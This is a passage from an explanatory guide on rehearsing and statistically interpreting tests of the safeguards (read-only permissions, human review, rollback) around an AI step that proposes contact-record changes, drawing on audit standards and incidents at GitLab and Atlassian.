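The administrator corrects the permissions, and the deputy tries again the next day on a fresh copy with a different batch of 200. This time the rollback takes 25 minutes, restoring 194 addresses and leaving six for a person to review because they were edited later. The observers confirm that the 194 addresses match their earlier values and that the six later edits and the other 39,800 contacts are unchanged. One reviewer handles the six remaining records in 36 minutes, so the whole recovery takes 61 minutes and would finish before the letters go out at four.

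| Part | Pass criterion | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only boundary | The database refuses all ten writes | It refuses all ten | Pass |
| Manual review | Reviewers catch at least 17 of 20 seeded errors | They catch 18 | Pass |
| Work by hand | Reviewers finish at least 54 of 60 items and every urgent one | They finish 58, including every urgent one | Pass |
| Batch failure | The apply step makes each of the 200 changes once | It makes each one once | Pass |
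| Rollback without the administrator, first attempt | The deputy finishes within 30 minutes, accounts for all 200 changes and overwrites no later edit | The database refuses the reversal | Fail |
| Rollback without the administrator, second attempt | The same | 25 minutes, with 194 restored and six deferred | Pass |

The six deferred records don't count as failures, because the criterion forbids overwriting later edits.

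### When a criterion fails

The manager responsible for the contact file should decide what to do about a failed criterion. The people who built the workflow can explain the failure, but they have an interest in keeping it running. The manager can stop the AI step until someone fixes the fault, let it run under limits, or accept the risk until a fixed date and record the reason. Whatever the manager decides, the original result and criterion stay in the report. In the example, the administrator is not really on a flight, so the manager could reasonably let the workflow run overnight, provided the administrator stays available.

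The plan should leave the manager no choice about some failures. If the AI step changes a contact, for example, the plan should require staff to stop the step immediately. Grance and colleagues likewise advise a test director to report critical lapses in safety or security at once, because the full report typically takes a few days to prepare.

After a repair, staff should repeat the failed part and any other part that the repair could have affected. The administrator's repair changed the database permissions. If she gave the new permission to a group that includes both the deputy's account and the AI step's account, the AI step could now write to the file. The operators therefore have to attempt the ten writes again, and in the example the database again refuses them all. The repair can't have affected how well the reviewers spot a wrong address, so they don't need another ten days of seeded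 errors.

| Repair | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Changed permissions | The ten writes, and any part that uses the changed account |
| New version of the apply step | The batch failure and the rollback |
| New review screen | The seeded errors |
| New model or prompt | The seeded errors, updated with the new version's typical mistakes |
| Rewritten instructions | The part they describe, preferably with somebody who hasn't done it before |

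The last row also applies to the second rollback in the example. The deputy had already practised the dry run, so some of the speed may have come from familiarity. Another trained colleague, if one is available, would be a better test of the instructions.

Repairs can also go beyond the fault that caused the failure. GitLab's plans after its outage included an owner for data durability, automated tests of restoring backups, hourly snapshots, and command prompts that show more clearly which server an engineer is using. The company focused on recovery instead of blocking particular commands because it reasoned that a safer delete command would prevent one kind of accident, but not data loss from a corrupted disk or the many other causes.

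### What the rules require

A law or standard can require an organisation to have a control without requiring it to test the control. GitLab might have satisfied such a rule because it had a backup procedure, even though the procedure was producing no backups.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the main catalogue of such requirements for US federal agencies, covers the contingency plan and its testing in separate controls. The plan must include recovery objectives, restoration priorities and named people with responsibilities. NIST lists "fallback to a manual mode" among the actions that such plans address. The testing control requires the agency to test the plan, review the results and start any corrective action needed. Each agency chooses how often to test and which tests to use.

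The basic backup control requires an agency to make and protect copies. Additional provisions, called enhancements, require it to test them. One requires the agency to check that it can retrieve backup information reliably and intact. Another requires it to restore selected functions from a sample of that information when it tests its contingency plan. An agency subject only to the basic control could therefore make backups for years without that control requiring it to restore one. NIST's minor release of August 2025 lists no contingency-planning control as added or revised.

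Swanson and colleagues match the type of exercise to the harm an outage would do. They consider a tabletop exercise sufficient for a low-impact system. A moderate-impact system calls for a functional exercise that includes some recovery from backup, and a high-impact system for a full-scale exercise with a move to another site. This scale suits the contact file badly because the file's main risk is wrong addresses that stay in use while everything appears to work. The file could probably be unavailable for a day without much harm, which would put it in the lowest group, but its owner should also base the rehearsal on the risk of wrong addresses.

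The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires firms to have continuity and recovery plans, backup policies and restoration procedures. Except for the smallest firms, they must test the plans at least once a year and after substantive changes to systems that support critical or important functions. They must also test backup and restoration procedures periodically. If a bank used AI to propose changes to customer records, its plans and tests would have to cover the systems involved, but DORA doesn't specifically require the bank to seed errors or measure how many its reviewers catch.

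Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system that only corrects business addresses is unlikely to count as high-risk.

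Article 14 requires a means of oversight but doesn't itself require anyone to test it. Article 9 requires the developer to test a high-risk system against the Act's requirements, including human oversight, before selling it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles specifically requires that organisation to measure how many wrong proposals its reviewers catch.

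## What a passed rehearsal shows

After the second rollback, every part of the contact rehearsal is marked as passed. These results support narrower claims than "the controls work", which the manager may be tempted to report.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The database refused ten writes | The AI step's account can't make those ten writes while the permissions stay the same | Routes that nobody tried |
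| Reviewers caught 18 of 20 seeded errors | These reviewers catch roughly 68% to 99% of errors like the seeded ones | Kinds of error that nobody seeded |
| Reviewers finished 58 of 60 items by hand | These two people can finish about that many in a morning, including the urgent ones | Whether the 58 corrections were right, and how the third day would go |
| The apply step made 200 changes once each | A rerun after one lost connection repeated nothing | A connection lost at a worse moment |
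| The deputy reversed a batch in 25 minutes | A deputy who has practised the dry run can reverse 200 changes, six of them with later edits | Bigger batches, and edits made during the reversal |

The refused writes are the firmest result, because a database with fixed permissions will refuse the same write every time. Trying an eleventh route would therefore be more useful than repeating one of the ten writes 300 times, which would show nothing new.

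The apply step is also a fixed program, but its result depends on when the connection drops. The risky moment is just after a commit, before the apply step receives the reply. A single cut at an arbitrary time will probably miss it, so a tester should pause the program at that moment and then cut the connection.

People and AI models vary from one attempt to the next. A reviewer may catch an old address on Tuesday and miss a similar one on Wednesday, so any claim about how well reviewers catch errors needs a sample of attempts.

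### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a control fails with probability *p* each time, independently of the other times. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

upper limit on *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate |
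|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing how often AI agents damage computer networks, uses it to estimate that showing a damage rate below 1% takes a few hundred clean runs in each test condition. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the exact formula to software that detects AI-written text. Showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms.

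The 5% means that if many organisations ran such tests and calculated the limit this way, the limit would be too low for at most 5% of them. It doesn't follow that any particular control has a 95% chance of being below its limit.

The formula also leaves out what is known about how a control works. After one successful rollback, it allows a failure rate as high as 95%, but someone who has read the reversal script would not expect it to fail that often. The script and the database's rules are better evidence about the rollback than the number of passed rehearsals. That number matters much more for reviewers, whose behavior can't be checked by reading a script.

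Because the reviewers missed two of the 20 errors, their catch rate needs a two-sided interval. The usual exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives 68% to 99%. The lower end is the catch rate at which 18 or more successes in 20 would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper end is the rate at which 18 or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. With 40 wrong proposals a week, anywhere from fewer than one to about 13 wrong addresses could be entering the file each week.

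The criterion of 17 out of 20 is therefore fairly weak. A team that really catches 70% of errors would pass it about 11% of the time, and a team that catches 90% would fail it about 13% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents whose output varies between runs, uses a stricter rule that passes an agent only if the whole interval is above the required rate. By that rule, catching 18 out of 20 is enough to claim a catch rate of 68%. To claim 80%, the organisation could seed 100 errors, because catching 90 of them gives an interval of 82% to 95%.

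A pass is also weaker evidence if the team repeated the test until it passed. If the 70% team took the test three times and reported its best score, its chance of passing would rise from 11% to 29%. *Two Conformal Constructions* therefore fixes the size of the audit in advance and warns that deciding when to stop based on the results requires a different calculation.

### When repeated tests are the same test

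The calculations assume that the results are independent. Suppose the operators made the 20 seeded errors from four old letters, with five versions of each that differ only in the names. A reviewer who catches one version will probably catch all five, so the test gives little more information than four independent errors would. Even if the reviewers caught all 20, the upper limit on their miss rate would be closer to 53% (*n* = 4) than to 14% (*n* = 20). *Two Conformal Constructions* raises the same concern about documents that share an author or come from related prompts.

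One command restored all 194 addresses in the rollback, so they count as one success. Likewise, in their recovery experiments on Git and SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi ran 16 scenarios on two sets of text and then repeated everything, but they count the 64 results as 16 types of scenario. The repeat showed that the outcomes were reproducible but provided no evidence about scenarios they had not tested.

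Independent errors can still be the wrong kinds of error. The log of real mistakes gives a rough idea of how many kinds the test has missed. In a method that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, the chance that the next error is of a new kind is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of errors seen

If staff sort 100 real errors by cause and six causes appear only once, about 6% of future errors will probably have a cause that isn't on the list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on that share that remains valid however often testers check it. The paper tests the limit by drawing 3,000 sessions at a time from 4,961 recorded ones. The failures in these sessions are already classified, so the paper can compare the limit with the true figure. An organisation can't make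 that comparison for its own future errors, but it can count the causes it has seen only once.

### Conformance and validity

A perfect score may show only that a program follows its own rules. Waghmare and Sufi checked the software that assigns AI agents' actions to their five reversibility classes. They ran 738 checks covering 633 different inputs, and the software gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected classes from the same rules the software follows. They describe the result as "implementation conformance" and say it doesn't validate the rules. In Sufi's AI-assisted review of a sample of tools, only about half the ratings matched the registry's.

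Suppose a program in the contact workflow rejects any proposal whose new address doesn't appear in the letter. A tester writes 500 letters, half with the address and half without, and the program sorts every one correctly. The program does what its designers intended, but an address in a letter may be three years out of date, and the program would get a perfect score even if every address in the test were out of date.

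To find out whether the rule is good, staff need evidence that doesn't come from the rule. They could phone 50 contacts whose addresses the program accepted and ask where they work. The calls take much longer than 500 automatic checks, so it makes sense to run the checks after every software change and make the calls a few times a year.

### A recovery method that worked for one site

Using a rehearsal to predict ordinary performance means assuming that conditions will be similar enough. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, call this the transport assumption and point out that the test doesn't check it. They study tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several stages. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failure in real use would send the agent back to the start, this record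 supports a claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, but only within ten attempts if it could keep its progress after a failure.

Scale often differs between a rehearsal and a real recovery. Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, mistakenly deleted 883 customer sites when it could restore only a few at a time, according to its post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022). Its engineers wanted to remove an outdated app from those sites, but the team requesting the removal supplied the sites' identification numbers instead of the app's. The deletion program accepted both kinds of number without a warning, and within 23 minutes the script had deleted sites belonging to 775 customers.

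Colleagues had reviewed how the script called the deletion program, but nobody had checked what the numbers referred to. The engineers had also tested it in staging, but the numbers didn't exist there, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. They then ran it on 30 live sites, and it correctly removed only the app. But the numbers for those 30 came from before the misunderstanding, so that success didn't show whether the next list was right. Similarly, a good result on this month's letters wouldn't predict how the contact workflow handles a box of old ones.

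Atlassian tested its backups continually and regularly restored data for single customers who had deleted their own. It had no procedure for putting hundreds of sites back into databases that other customers were still using. The first method it used had about 70 steps and took around 48 hours per batch, so restoring every site would have taken three weeks. The engineers then developed a second method that kept the old site numbers, which eliminated more than half of the steps. Customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian met its target for data loss but missed its target for recovery time.

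The deletion also removed contact details that Atlassian needed during the recovery. Many customers couldn't open a support ticket because the form required a valid site address, and the company had no complete list of whom to call. Restoring one site in a test wouldn't have revealed this problem, because the support system would have been working normally for everyone else.

In August 2022, Atlassian planned quarterly exercises, the first matching the scale of the April deletion. By November, it had held a tabletop exercise and was preparing a hands-on restoration of invented sites.

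In the contact rehearsal, the slow part is the manual work afterwards. Six of the 200 records, or 3%, needed manual attention. At the same rate, a batch of 950 changes would leave about 29 records to handle, which would take 174 minutes, or 87 if two reviewers shared them. If the database part still took 25 minutes, the recovery would take 112 of the 120 minutes before the letters go out. If all 40,000 records were wrong, 1,200 would need manual attention, which is 120 hours' work, or ten days for both reviewers. The rehearsal therefore supports a claim only about batches of around 200, and the organisation should rehearse a rollback of 950 changes before relying on it.

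### Edits, observers and later changes

Testers edited six records before the rehearsal's rollback began, but nobody edited anything while it was running. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments have the same gap. PostgreSQL should correctly handle an edit made to the contact file during the rollback, because the version check is part of the update command. This is easy to test. A script can keep editing random contacts on the copy during the rollback, and the testers can then check that every edit is still there.

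Staff may also work differently when they know they are being tested. A director had announced the morning of manual work as an exercise, and two observers were taking notes, so the reviewers probably took fewer breaks and followed the instructions more closely than they would on an ordinary Thursday. Their 58 items are better evidence of what they can do than of what they usually do. This is less of a problem for the seeded-error test, because the errors were hidden among two weeks of normal proposals. For the manual work, the organisation can compare the rehearsal with the log of the next real outage.

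Fresh staff can also make a test look better. Turan acknowledges that his simulated reviewer never makes a mistake before tiring, so the simulation probably lets through too few dangerous actions. A rehearsal held only in the morning, when staff are fresh, has a similar bias.

Results also stop applying when the workflow changes. If the company hosting the model replaces it, the same reviewers' catch rate can fall, because the new model may make fewer but more convincing mistakes. A catch rate applies only to the reviewers and kinds of error it was measured on, so a change in either calls for a new measurement.

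A change to the database's structure can be harder to notice. Suppose an administrator adds a separate column for the country, and the apply step starts to fill it in. The old rollback script still restores only the address, so a contact wrongly moved from Leeds to Lyon would end up with a Leeds address in France, and the script would report success. Anyone who changes the structure of the contacts table should therefore rerun the rollback and compare every column with its earlier value.

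### How test evidence ages

Some controls can break without anyone noticing, as GitLab's backup program did. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems have the same problem, because a safety valve stuck open looks normal until somebody needs it to close. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, their lecture slides on such systems, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate how much of the time a control will be broken without anyone knowing.

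Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate of λ a year, and a test every *T* years finds and repairs them. At time *t* after a test, the probability that the control has broken is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. It rises from zero just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next. The average is half of that:

average unavailability ≈ λ*T*/2

If the rollback develops a hidden fault once every five years on average, λ is 0.2 per year. With a yearly test, the rollback is unavailable 0.2 × 1/2 = 10% of the time, or about 36 days a year. With a quarterly test, this falls to 0.2 × 0.25/2 = 2.5%, or about nine days.

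These figures assume that the test finds every fault, which requires test conditions identical to those of a real emergency. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, consider this unrealistic, though sometimes close enough. They divide faults into those the test can reveal, a share *C*, and those that stay hidden until a full overhaul every *L* years or a real emergency. The formula then has two terms:

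average unavailability ≈ *C*λ*T*/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L*/2

For the contact file, the overhaul could be a full-scale exercise on equipment identical to the live system. Suppose the ordinary rollback test can reveal 70% of faults, and a full exercise every two years reveals the rest.

| Ordinary test | If it finds every fault | If it finds 70% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10% | 13% |
| Quarterly | 2.5% | 7.8% |
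| Monthly | 0.8% | 6.6% |

In the last column, six percentage points come from faults that the ordinary test can't find, however often staff run it, so moving from quarterly to monthly tests achieves little. Holding the full exercise every year while keeping the quarterly tests would do more, reducing the figure from 7.8% to 4.8%.

An office with one contact file won't have enough failures to estimate λ well, and its faults are unlikely to arrive at a constant rate because many will come with a software update or a change of permissions. The formula is still useful for comparing schedules, but testing right after each change will probably find more faults than running the same test on a fixed date.

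### Design and operation

Auditors distinguish between a control that would work if people followed it and one that people have followed. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies, and its *AS 2201* directs auditors to test both the design and the operation of a control. A control's design is effective if it would meet its purpose when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. Its operation is effective if it is working as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

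The first rollback attempt failed because the deputy had no permission to run the script. The design was effective, since the script was sound and worked whenever the administrator ran it. An auditor who had only read the script and the instructions could have approved the design without discovering the missing permission.

The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually provide. From least to most, they are asking people about the control, watching them carry it out, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again independently. Asking is never enough alone. To test manual review in the last way, an auditor could take 50 approved proposals, read the letters and decide each one without seeing the reviewer's decision.

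Testing over a longer period also provides more evidence. Companies that handle other organisations' financial data can obtain an independent report on their controls, called a SOC 1 report. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025), a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, typically six to 12 months. The rehearsal's morning of manual work provides little evidence of how the controls would operate over such a period. Seeding two errors a day for six months would produce about 250 results instead of 20, and provide much more evidence about the reviewers.

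Automated controls are easier to keep track of. The PCAOB lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if the control hasn't changed and the company still has effective control over program changes and access. The auditor must also consider the data the control uses and eventually test the control again. No comparable check exists for a reviewer's attention, but the organisation can do something similar for the read-only boundary by exporting the permissions every night and comparing them with the list from the rehearsal. As long as the lists and the stored functions match, the ten refusals remain good evidence.

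### When failure rates can be multiplied

Suppose the program that checks proposals against letters misses 20% of wrong proposals, and the reviewers miss 10%. It is tempting to conclude that only 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% get past both, which would be about one a week. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reviewers miss, given that the program missed)

The reviewers' overall miss rate can replace the last term only if reviewers miss the errors that get past the program at that same rate. If the program misses only errors that the reviewers catch, no errors get through. If the program also misses every error that the reviewers miss, 10% of errors get through, or four a week. Testing the two controls separately can't show how much their misses overlap.

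Shared causes are common. For example, a scanner that stamps old letters with today's date misleads both the program and the reviewers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe this mathematically. If two events each have probability *r* and depend on the same hidden condition, the probability of both is *r*, whereas multiplying would give *r*². When *r* is 10%, the probability of both is 10% rather than 1%.

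Failures that affect all of a system's components at once can cause most of its downtime, even if they are a small share of all failures. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a system that needs at least two of its three identical sensors to work. Each sensor fails about once in a million hours, and engineers test them yearly. If 10% of the failures affect all three sensors at once, those failures account for about 87% of the time the system is unavailable. Adding a fourth sensor of the same type would do little to reduce that downtime.

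One control can also weaken another. If the checking program becomes stricter and sends reviewers more doubtful proposals, they have more to read and may catch a smaller share of the errors, as in Turan's simulation.

Another weakness of the contact workflow is that its boundary, log and rollback all depend on the database administrator's account. Anyone who takes over that account could grant the AI step write permission and delete the prior values. Rehearsing the three controls separately would not reveal this shared dependence.

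Operators can measure how well successive controls work together by sending the same seeded errors through all of them and counting how many reach the apply step. This takes a large sample. If the true rate is 2%, only about two of every 100 seeded errors will get through, and supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes 299 seeded errors with none getting through.

### Whether rehearsals breed false confidence

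A manager who sees several passed rehearsals may cut the audit, raise the daily cap or send the administrator on holiday without a deputy. Rehearsals could then leave the organisation less safe than if it had never tested anything and stayed cautious. Atlassian's experience gives this objection some support, because its script had passed a peer review, a staging test and a live run before it deleted the 883 sites. However, Atlassian doesn't say in its review that these successes made anybody less careful, so the incident doesn't show that they caused the deletion.

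Rehearsal is useful mainly for the failures it finds. The contact rehearsal showed that only one person could undo a batch, and that person was in the building that afternoon. Waghmare and Sufi had to try a documented undo command during a Git merge to find that it loses part of the merge. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. One refused reversal was enough to prove that the deputy couldn't undo a batch, whereas one successful reversal leaves many questions unanswered.

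An organisation that never rehearses can also be overconfident. GitLab had not tested any of its daily backups but still assumed they existed. On balance, the risk of false confidence is a reason to report passes carefully and make the next rehearsal harder, rather than to leave the rollback untested.

A careful report gives each control its own statement, with the result, the conditions under which staff obtained it, and the date or event after which nobody should rely on it. The statement for manual review would include the 68% to 99% interval and the kinds of error the operators seeded. The statement for the rollback could read as follows:

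On 16 June 2026, the deputy administrator ran the rollback on a batch of 200 address changes in 25 minutes, using the written instructions. The script restored 194 addresses and overwrote no later edits, and a reviewer resolved the other six records in a further 36 minutes. An attempt on 15 June failed because the deputy's account lacked a permission, which the administrator has since granted. She also practised the dry run that day. She worked on a copy of the contact file, with the live versions of the apply step, the rollback script and the table structure. Nobody edited the copy during the reversal, and the exercise included no letters or merged contacts. The result supports using the rollback for up to 200 address changes until 16 September 2026, or until anyone changes the script, the apply step, the contacts table or the deputy's permissions, or the deputy leaves, if any of these happens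 sooner. For a larger batch, staff should stop the apply step, call the administrator and expect the recovery to take longer than 61 minutes.
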